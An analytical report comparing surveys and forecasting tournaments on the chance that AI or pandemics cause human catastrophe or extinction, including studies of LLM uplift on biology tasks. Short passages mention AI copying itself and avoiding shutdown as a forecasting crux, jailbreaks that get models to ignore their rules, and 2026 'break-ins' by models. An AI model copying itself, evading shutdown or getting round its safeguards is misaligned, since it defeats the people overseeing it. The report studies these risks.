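None of the four questions is about extinction alone. In the 2025 *FAQ* of AI Impacts, which ran the survey, Katja Grace acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the 5 per cent represents extinction. She suspects the share may be low, because some respondents wrote in other kinds of disaster and AI researchers seem to worry more about those. If the share were a tenth, the median estimate of extinction would be around 0.5 per cent, lower than the conference participants' 2 per cent for engineered pandemics.

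A 2019 survey of 524 machine-learning researchers gave a lower figure, a median of 2 per cent for an extremely bad outcome, according to the journal version of the study by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. In a 2022 survey of researchers in natural language processing, 36 per cent agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

### Low response and self-selection

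The survey had a response rate of 15 per cent, so the views of those who did not respond could change the result. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* connected the survey with effective altruism. That movement increasingly treats AI as an existential threat, which its critics say distracts from present harms such as discrimination.

AI Impacts has a fairly good answer to the criticism that worried people were more likely to respond. The invitation offered $50 and did not mention risk. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 per cent finished the survey, so few people quit out of annoyance at the questions about extinction. Only about a tenth of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had given the subject little or no thought gave the same median estimate as everyone else, 5 per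 cent.

This makes a large bias unlikely, but a small one could still change the median. About 58 per cent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance. If 48 per cent of the people who did not respond would have said the same, the median for the whole group would fall below 5 per cent. Bias would have less effect on the finding that many researchers are worried. Even if people who did not respond were only half as likely as respondents to give an extremely bad outcome a chance of 10 per cent or more, 22 per cent of all the researchers contacted would still do so.

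Self-selection has a much larger effect when people choose to attend an event about AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at one such event at Harvard University, using a question adapted from the second one in the table. Before the event, the median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent, roughly ten times the researchers' figure. The wording was slightly different and AI had advanced for more than two years, but the main reason for the gap is probably that worried people were more likely to attend. Self-selection may also have affected the 2008 survey, since people who thought global catastrophe unlikely had little reason to attend a conference about it.

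### Warnings and surveys from 2025 and 2026

The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to need about 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, without human help. AI systems have since settled several famous open problems, more than twenty years ahead of that forecast. We can't infer from this whether the researchers' estimates of danger were too low, but people who were wrong about how soon powerful AI would arrive may also have been wrong about how much time there would be to make it safe.

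AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024 and said in October 2025 that the results were coming soon. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a separate 2026 survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, only 35 per cent of Grace's respondents said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, while 38 per cent said faster progress would. The questions and samples differ, so the comparison only suggests that opinion has changed, and researchers may want to slow down because of fears other than extinction.

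Some individual estimates from 2026 are for extinction in the strict sense, over a much shorter period. In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Spread evenly, 10 per cent over a decade is about 1 in 95 a year, ten times the yearly risk implied by Ord's 10 per cent over a century.

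Hubinger was speaking for himself, not Anthropic, and later said that the risk from today's models was low, according to the Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. His estimate is therefore almost entirely about systems that do not yet exist. He works on preventing this outcome, so he knows the problem unusually well, but he is also an unrepresentative judge, because people who think a danger is negligible rarely spend their careers on it.

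That same week Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10 per cent within a decade did not seem unreasonable. He also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Because Hinton was responding to a figure already in the news, his answer is weaker evidence than if he had arrived at the same number independently.

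### Wording, anchoring and professional bias

The most extreme example of sensitivity to wording comes from an experiment with American college graduates, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2023. When asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, they gave a median answer of 5 per cent. When asked for it as "1 in X" and given examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, they gave a median of 1 in 15 million. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that the first answer is 750,000 times the second.

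AI Impacts doubts that AI researchers made the same mistake. Somebody who believed the risk was one in a million and wanted to type a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject had presumably met other examples of rare events, yet they gave somewhat higher numbers than the rest, with a median of 9 per cent on the specific questions. These points are reasonable, but quantitative training did not protect the researchers from other wording effects. They gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and the same chance that every occupation could be automated by 2116, although the two achievements are nearly the same.

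Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number one has already heard. In a commentary on Ord's table, Aird is unusually open about this, and describes moving substantially towards Ord's estimates merely on learning them, because Ord was intelligent and had thought about the subject for much longer. That is a sensible way for one person to form a view, but if many people do it, a single guess can look like a consensus.

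Three of the four rows in the first table are also linked to one small institution, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Sandberg, Bostrom, Armstrong and Ord all worked. Aird warns that the estimates in the database are unlikely to be very independent, because the estimators had often seen one another's figures and talked at length.

Large surveys have a similar difficulty. If n people's errors have an average correlation of ρ (the Greek letter rho), averaging their estimates removes only as much error as averaging

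n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With no correlation, 2,778 researchers count as 2,778. With a correlation of only 0.2, they count as five. Researchers who read the same papers, follow the same news and use the same AI systems could easily share that much error, and inviting more of them would hardly help.

Professional bias makes it hard to use the AI survey to rank these risks. Grace and colleagues did not ask respondents to estimate the chance of extinction by disease. Comparing the respondents' 5 per cent estimate for AI with a biologist's estimate for pandemics would reflect differences between the two professions as much as between the two dangers. Specialists know more about their own subject, but may also have more practice at imagining how things go wrong in it.

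A better design asks the same people about both total risk and risk from AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, first from any source and then directly from AI. Their estimates show how much of the total risk each person attributes to AI. They do not separate pandemics from other causes, and a catastrophe that killed just over a tenth of humanity would leave billions alive.

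### How much weight the estimates can bear

In *An analysis and evaluation of methods currently used to quantify the likelihood of existential hazards* (2020), Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed methods ranging from individual opinion and surveys to models and extrapolation from past events. They compared the methods on rigour, treatment of uncertainty, ease of use and value for communication and policy. They found no single best method, but concluded that people who study existential risk often rely on poorly executed versions of these methods when better versions are available.

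By that standard, most of the estimates above are weak evidence. They are opinions with no published calculation behind them, and some of the people who gave them say so. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose 10 per cent estimate appears in Aird's database, called it "kind of a random number" and said he would give different numbers if asked again.

The surveys are better evidence of what experts believe than of how likely extinction is. They show that concern about extinction extends beyond a few eccentrics in AI. They also give some support to ranking engineered pandemics above natural ones, because there are independent reasons to think that humans, who have long survived natural pandemics, might be more vulnerable to engineered ones. The ranking of AI against engineered pandemics has less support. It rests mainly on the judgement of a few people who knew one another, and it could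 change if they had to estimate only the risk of extinction.

### Missing estimates for infertility and depopulation

The 2008 survey did not include infertility or low fertility among its causes, and neither is among Pamlin and Armstrong's twelve risks. Participants in the survey could add their own risks, and they suggested totalitarian world government, asteroid impacts and contamination brought back by space probes, but Sandberg and Bostrom do not mention anyone suggesting a failure to reproduce. Ord's table puts the risk from other environmental damage, a category that includes overpopulation, at 1 in 1,000.

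These omissions show that the people who drew up the lists did not consider reproductive decline a leading danger, at a time when the world's fertility rate was still above replacement. No participant had to consider the evidence on sperm counts or birth rates and give a number, so the omissions should not be treated as estimates of zero.

The forecast periods were also too short to capture extinction through infertility. They end in 2100 or 2120, centuries before low fertility could cause extinction. Even if every birth on Earth stopped in 2030, the youngest people would be 70 in 2100, and some would probably still be alive. A participant who was certain that this would happen could still correctly have given a zero per cent chance of extinction before 2100. Under Ord's definition, the catastrophe would count as soon as the loss of reproduction became permanent.

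## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Participants forecast the risks from AI, pathogens and nuclear war and then tried to change one another's minds, typically spending dozens of hours on the tournament. Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts, and 80 were experts. For each risk, the institute separately reports the answers of domain experts, the participants it had recruited for their knowledge of that risk.

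### Stages, rewards and definitions

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined an online group made up of either superforecasters or experts, where they compared reasons and could revise their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for another round of argument and revision. Finally, everyone saw the other groups' forecasts and arguments and could revise once more.

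The organisers paid for accuracy only on questions with answers due by 2024 or 2030. They could not do this for extinction by 2100, because nobody would be alive to receive the money if extinction happened, and a participant who correctly forecast survival would wait 78 years for it. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had already identified slow feedback as a reason why normal tournaments suit this subject badly. For later dates, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict what the other superforecasters and experts will say, and earn more the closer their predictions are to those groups' actual forecasts. They also gave prizes for good written arguments.

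Reciprocal scoring tests whether people understand their opponents. A participant who put a risk at 10 per cent but expected a group median of 1 per cent could report both figures without penalty, but would not be rewarded if 10 per cent was correct.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of that period, and extinction as a fall to fewer than 5,000 people. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* says that probably nothing in recorded history would count as a catastrophe by this standard, since the Black Death killed people over decades. Neither definition covers an AI takeover that leaves most people alive, although Ord's definition does.

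### The medians for 2100

The organisers treated pathogens differently from AI. They and their funders worried about information hazards, meaning harm from spreading true information. Months of written debate about how a disease might kill everyone could have helped someone who wanted to cause this. The organisers therefore kept catastrophe and extinction by pathogen out of the main tournament and asked about them only in surveys before and after it, where participants gave a number without explaining or discussing it. Participants did debate smaller epidemics and all the AI questions.

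The table gives the final medians for 2100, which come from Clancy and the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Cause | Superforecasters: catastrophe | Superforecasters: extinction | Domain experts: catastrophe | Domain experts: extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 12% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.85% | 0.01% | 4% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 1.5% | 0.01% |
| Any cause | 9% | 1% | 20% | 6% |

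Both the experts and the superforecasters thought AI was more likely than disease to cause human extinction. The experts' median estimate for AI was 3 per cent, about three times their total of 1.01 per cent for pathogens. The superforecasters' median for AI was 0.38 per cent, about thirty times their total of 0.012 per cent for pathogens.

The superforecasters gave AI and pathogens similar chances of causing a catastrophe, at 2.13 per cent and 1.85 per cent. They ranked AI as the greater extinction risk almost entirely because of what they expected to happen after the first tenth of humanity had died. Their extinction figure for AI is 18 per cent of their catastrophe figure, compared with only about 1 per cent for engineered pathogens. Astral Codex Ten suggests that participants rated AI the most likely cause of extinction because it could deliberately hunt down survivors. The experts' median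 extinction figure is 25 per cent of their median catastrophe figure for both AI and engineered pathogens, although the AI experts and the biorisk experts were largely different people.

The superforecasters' medians for extinction by AI, pathogens, nuclear war and natural events such as asteroids add up to less than half a per cent, yet their median for extinction from any cause was 1 per cent. These figures can be consistent, because medians do not add up the way probabilities do. Suppose one forecaster gives 1 per cent to AI alone, another gives 1 per cent to disease alone, and a third gives 1 per cent to nuclear war alone. The median for each danger is zero, but the median total is 1 per cent. The pathogen totals above, which add two medians, are approximate for the same reason.

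None of the tournament's 14 questions on biological risk dealt with infertility.

### Seven biorisk experts

The 1 per cent estimate for pathogens comes from very few people. Williams, who wrote up the biological results with the institute, reports that 14 biorisk experts answered the survey before the tournament and only seven answered the one afterwards. The median of seven answers is the fourth highest. Even if the seven had been a random sample of all biorisk experts, there would be only an 88 per cent chance that the median of the whole profession lay between their second-lowest and second-highest answers.

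The biorisk experts were not a random sample. Eight of the original 14 were graduate students. The Forecasting Research Institute had advertised partly through organisations that work on existential risk and through an online forum for effective altruists, and it expects that its biorisk experts were more worried than attendees of an ordinary health security conference would be. Readers of the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted from the full report that about 42 per cent of the experts, across all subjects, had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9 per cent of the superforecasters, and that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, against 19 per cent of the superforecasters. One reader argued that spending months debating the end of the world with strangers is an odder choice for a working scientist than for someone who forecasts as a hobby, so the experts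 who stayed may have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas.

The superforecasters' estimate for pathogens comes from a better sample, since 73 of them answered the last survey, but their median for extinction by engineered pathogen fell from 0.1 per cent before the tournament to 0.01 per cent after it. Dropout does not explain the fall, because Williams found the same pattern among people who answered both surveys. Participants had discussed epidemics in the meantime, and may have concluded that killing everyone was harder than they had thought. But they gave no reasons, so we cannot tell whether they had reconsidered the risk or found it hard to choose between two tiny numbers.

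### Base rates for large epidemics

Participants did give reasons for their forecasts of smaller epidemics, those that kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within five years. Most teams began with a base rate. They disagreed about which centuries to count and how far to trust old death tolls, and their estimates ran from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent a year, most often 0.3 to 0.35 per cent. Over the 77 years to 2100, a steady 0.3 per cent a year adds up to

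1 − 0.997^77 ≈ 21%

and several teams arrived at 20 to 24 per cent. The figure is close to Marani and colleagues' estimate that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza should occur about once in 400 years.

The final medians for natural pathogens were far lower, at 3.6 per cent among superforecasters (about one such epidemic in 2,100 years) and 8.1 per cent among experts (about one in 900). Forecasters' main reason was that vaccines, antibiotics and disease surveillance did not exist for most of the historical record. One team added that many of the worst epidemics happened when an existing disease reached people with no previous exposure to it, as smallpox did in the Americas. Few such populations remain, so a comparable disaster would need a new pathogen. Teams also cited faster travel, ageing populations and changes in land use as factors that could raise the risk.

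The discount for medicine may be too large. In simulations by Madhav and colleagues, which include vaccines and other countermeasures, a once-in-a-century pandemic kills at least 68 million people, just under 1 per cent of humanity. Interpolating between their results gives a yearly chance of about 0.7 per cent for a pandemic that kills more than 1 per cent, which is higher than the historical base rate. Even if the superforecasters were ten times too optimistic about epidemics of this size, that would be weak evidence about extinction, which requires a disease at least a hundred times as deadly.

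For engineered pandemics, most teams counted only past attacks that had caused enough deaths to qualify, so the base rate was zero for nearly every question on biological weapons. The forecasts therefore depended on judgement. Participants generally expected technology to put dangerous pathogens within reach of more people, but they disagreed about how hard it would be to make one lethal and contagious enough to kill that many people. Many also doubted that a government would want a weapon it could not direct at a chosen target.

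### Where superforecasters and experts part

The two groups disagreed far more about whether an engineered pandemic would cause extinction than about whether one would happen. The superforecasters gave a 4 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity by 2100, and the experts gave 10.25 per cent. The experts' median for extinction by this route was a hundred times the superforecasters'.

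To find the source of the difference, Clancy estimated how likely each group thought extinction was once an engineered pandemic had begun. This first required adjusting the forecasts, because participants who expected AI to transform the world, or some other danger to end it, left less time for a pandemic. Clancy inferred from the experts' other answers a 30 per cent chance that one of these things would happen by 2100. Dividing 10.25 per cent by the remaining 70 per cent gives about 14.6 per cent, the experts' implied chance of an engineered pandemic in a world that otherwise stays much as it is now.

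Clancy then assumed that a more dangerous period begins around 2037 or 2038, when wider access to biotechnology makes such pandemics more frequent, and that extinction by engineered pathogen is impossible before then. The yearly risks that best fitted the forecasts were 0.08 per cent for a pandemic and 0.00016 per cent for extinction among superforecasters, and 0.58 and 0.0229 per cent among experts. The chance of extinction, given a pandemic, is one divided by the other:

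Superforecasters: 0.00016 / 0.08 = 0.2%

Experts: 0.0229 / 0.58 = 3.9%

On this calculation, superforecasters expected about one engineered pandemic in 500 to end humanity, and experts about one in 26. The experts' estimate of yearly extinction risk is 143 times as high, partly because they expected pandemics to occur seven times as often, but more because they thought each one was twenty times as likely to kill everybody.

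The figure for experts is probably too low, because Clancy keeps the higher pandemic rate going until 2100, although the experts expected it to fall after 2050. That assumption gives a 32 per cent chance of at least one engineered pandemic by 2100, more than twice what the experts forecast. The same extinction risk is then spread over more pandemics, so each one looks less dangerous. Dividing the original medians instead gives 0.25 per cent for superforecasters and nearly 10 per cent for experts, which means even more of the disagreement is about what happens after a pandemic starts.

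| Engineered pathogen, by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills more than 1% of humanity | 4% | 10.25% | 2.6 |
| Kills more than 10% | 0.85% | 4% | 4.7 |
| Leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |

The experts and superforecasters disagree mostly about whether a pandemic that had killed a tenth of humanity would go on to kill nearly all the rest. The experts' medians imply a one in four chance, and the superforecasters' about one in 85. The chance depends on islands, isolated communities, natural resistance and the speed of countermeasures, and the evidence on those favours the superforecasters. Even their estimate is more pessimistic than that of Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who assumed that one pandemic in 10,000 would end humanity, though they had milder pandemics in mind as well.

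The experts' higher estimates are also hard to trace to any particular cause. The two groups gave fairly similar answers when the organisers asked about laboratory escapes and the use of biological weapons. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with these routes, or that the experts were thinking of routes the questions did not cover.

### Reasons to prefer one group

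*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the results, reports that neither side changed its views much after four months of argument. Anyone who uses the numbers therefore has to decide which side to believe. Clancy put the chance that the superforecasters were right at about three in four.

One of Clancy's reasons is that people who were good at predicting other participants' answers gave lower estimates of risk. Among superforecasters, the best fifth at this put the chance of extinction from any cause at 0.4 per cent and the worst fifth at 7 per cent. Among experts, the corresponding figures were 1.1 and 32 per cent. The forecasts of people who understand the other side's arguments and still reject them deserve some extra weight. But the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters predicted others'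 answers better than experts did only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another, so their scores may partly reflect how well they know each other.

Clancy also noticed that participants who worried more about one danger tended to worry more about the others. The third most concerned about AI gave a 0.14 per cent chance that natural events such as asteroids or volcanoes would cause a catastrophe by 2100, against 0.01 per cent among the least concerned third. AI has no obvious bearing on asteroids, so temperament probably affected the answers. Clancy thinks pessimists are more likely to become experts on catastrophe, whereas superforecasters who are too optimistic learn to correct for it when their forecasts fail. But they learn this from questions about the next year or two, and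 the correction may not carry over to unprecedented events.

The last reason comes from a 2014 study in which experts estimated how likely various groups were to carry out a biological attack between 2013 and 2022. Their middle estimates add up to 2.75 attacks and their lowest to 1.23, but there appears to have been only one. This is very thin evidence, as Clancy acknowledges. If the true expected number had been 2.75, there would still have been a 24 per cent chance of one attack or none.

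### The accuracy review of 2025

The tournament asked 172 questions, counting each date separately, and 38 of them had known answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) compares those answers with the forecasts.

AI had improved faster than either group expected. Participants had forecast how language models would score on three standard tests, which covered mathematics, general knowledge and understanding long texts. They had also forecast when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

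| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

In each of the four cases, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Fair odds in favour of the experts as judges of AI progress are around 3 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, but that would count a single surprise four times, since the same general advance raised all the scores.

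The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts seem to have expected rapid technical change across fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate.

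Across all 38 questions, the groups were almost equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but the typical individual did no better than simple rules which assume that nothing will change or that current trends will continue. Those rules do well when most questions concern slow trends or rare events that did not happen, but they would fail badly in the year of a catastrophe.

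The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust, but it found no significant correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their long-run forecasts for any of the risks. The most accurate quarter of participants were not clearly more or less worried than the rest. The experts were about as accurate as the superforecasters on the short-run questions, which weakens Clancy's argument that a good record should favour the superforecasters.

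Humanity's survival since 2022 does not help show whether superforecasters or experts were more accurate. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction by AI before 2030 at 0.0001 per cent and experts put it at 0.02 per cent, so both groups would have expected humanity to survive this long. Even survival until 2100 would favour a forecast of 0.38 per cent over one of 3 per cent by a factor of only 1.03.

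The error about AI progress matters more, but correcting it would not bring the superforecasters' estimates up to the experts'. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, AI able to replace human labour cheaply and completely, would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the median estimate for human extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent for superforecasters and from 2 to 6 per cent for experts. A superforecaster who became certain of such AI by 2070 because of recent progress would thus roughly quadruple their estimate, which would still be a sixth of the experts' estimate under the same assumption. If such AI arrived much sooner, the increase might be larger, because people would have less time to make it safe.

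The tournament ended a month before the release of ChatGPT. In an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried than most, recalled that many colleagues saw recent progress in AI as the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. He also noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the experts in his part of the tournament, and thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions. In May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, the institute asked a few participants whether they wanted to change their forecasts, and most did not.

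### Sceptics and the concerned

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller project on AI risk alone, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The project brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. Staff at the funder Open Philanthropy and other effective altruists had recommended the concerned experts. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

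Both groups estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy under $1 trillion a year. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. The debate contributed little to this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three credited the greater attention that politicians and the public had given AI risk since GPT-4.

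Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main reason they disagreed. Both expected powerful AI. The sceptics gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88 per cent. They disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Sceptics thought that killing everyone would remain hard, and they expected fewer systems to develop dangerous goals and society to respond better than the concerned group did.

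The two groups also reasoned from different starting points. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned participants began from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Neither starting point is easy to test. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable within the next thousand years at 30 per cent, and the concerned group put it at 40 per cent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing and about how often such harm would end in extinction.

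Participants also looked for cruxes, events before 2030 that would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The sceptics wanted demonstrations of danger more than arguments for it. The 2026 Anthropic break-ins are closer to such a demonstration than anything available in 2023, but the models involved were carrying out an assigned task and did not try to escape shutdown.

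### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

The institute now runs a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. Even so, the great majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence.

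In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the same panel about catastrophe again, with the same threshold of a tenth of humanity. It asked participants to imagine either slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, or rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work.

| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
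|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even assuming rapid progress, the figure for 2100 is slightly below the 12 per cent that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022 without assuming any particular speed. The institute recruited the two groups differently, so it is more likely that the earlier group was unusually worried than that experts have become calmer.

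Assuming rapid progress in AI, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 per cent and attributed about two-thirds of the risk to AI. Assuming slow progress, the median expert attributed roughly 30 per cent of the risk to AI and the rest to pandemics, nuclear war and other causes.

The institute did not ask the panel about extinction. If a quarter of AI catastrophes killed everyone, as the tournament experts' medians imply, a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe would mean a 2.5 per cent chance of extinction. The superforecasters' ratio would make it 1.8 per cent. Some of that risk might also be risk from disease, because the forecasters who gave AI the largest share of the risk argued that AI was becoming involved in every route to catastrophe.

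## Where the AI and pandemic routes meet

A person could use AI to help cause a pandemic, or an AI system could cause one itself. Either event would be both an AI disaster and a pandemic, so adding separate estimates of AI and pandemic risk can count it twice. AI could also reduce the danger from disease by helping scientists detect outbreaks and develop vaccines and treatments.

Researchers have mostly studied how people could misuse AI. Ord argued that biotechnology becomes more dangerous as more people learn to use it. A chatbot that could give a beginner the advice of an experienced virologist might greatly increase the number of people who can use it, all at once.

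### A forecast of human-caused epidemics

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, tried to estimate the size of this effect. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, reached certain levels of ability. According to the institute's summary, 78 per cent of the experts had a doctorate, and 59 per cent reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

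| Assumption | Median expert's chance of the epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a known virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row would require AI companies to keep their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private and to protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules. They would also require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. The United States has recently imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a notice in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Keeping weights private is harder to ensure, because some developers publish theirs and nobody can recall the copies.

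AI had already passed the test in the second row. Williams and colleagues, working with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, gave the test to OpenAI's o3 model, which matched a top team of virologists. The median participant had not expected this until after 2030.

The true risk was not necessarily 1.5 per cent. People who imagine AI passing a test years early will probably also imagine it being ahead of schedule in other ways, such as being useful in a real laboratory. If the test was just easier for AI than they expected, passing it is weaker evidence of those other abilities.

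A later survey gives some support to this reading. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists how likely a similar event was, a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was still 0.3 per cent, even though o3 had passed the test by then. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, so respondents disagreed widely even though the two surveys' medians agree.

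The outbreak in this survey could be an accident or an attack, and 0.3 per cent may be too low for both together. Many virologists suspect that the influenza epidemic of 1977, which killed perhaps 700,000 people, began with a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. One such event in a century would suggest a yearly chance closer to 1 per cent.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives a similar estimate for attacks by one person, in which AI raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent. The two studies are not independent, since the Forecasting Research Institute helped run a survey for this one as well.

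All these figures are for an epidemic far short of extinction. One that killed 100,000 people would kill about one person in 80,000. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that one pandemic in 10,000 from laboratory research would end humanity. If one in 10,000 of these epidemics did the same, a yearly chance of 1.5 per cent would give an extinction risk of about 0.015 per cent a century. That is probably too high, because most epidemics that kill 100,000 people are much milder than the pandemics Millett and Snyder-Beattie had in mind.

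A fivefold rise in the risk of a large epidemic also need not mean a fivefold rise in the risk of extinction. AI might mainly help people start epidemics with known pathogens, which are very unlikely to cause extinction.

### Trials of AI assistance

The forecasts depend on how much AI helps people in practice, which researchers can partly measure. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised controlled trial by the non-profit Active Site. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks on a series of biology tasks without human guidance. About half had only the internet. The others also had leading AI models, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

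Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance.

So few people finished that the trial could have missed a substantial effect. Even ten successes with AI and five without would not have been statistically significant by the usual standard. When Hong and colleagues later pooled the results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The uncertainty range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have done anything from reducing the chance of success by about a quarter to more than doubling it. The trial also covered only beginners. A trained biologist would start much closer to being able to do harm, and might gain either more or less from AI than a beginner would.

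AI helped much more when all the work took place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of problems related to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts who worked without AI on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison. The AI models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices were not using them as well as they could have.

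Getting correct answers from a chatbot is still far from being able to do the laboratory work. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews how far benchmark results are from an estimate of real-world risk. One explanation for the gap between the two studies is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing laboratory work and cannot easily get from text. If tacit knowledge explained the whole gap, better chatbots would add little danger.

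*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) analysed conversations from the Active Site trial and found that the AI models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could find a larger effect. The 2025 result is evidence that practical skill was a barrier, but it is a poor guide to what a beginner could do with a model from late 2026.

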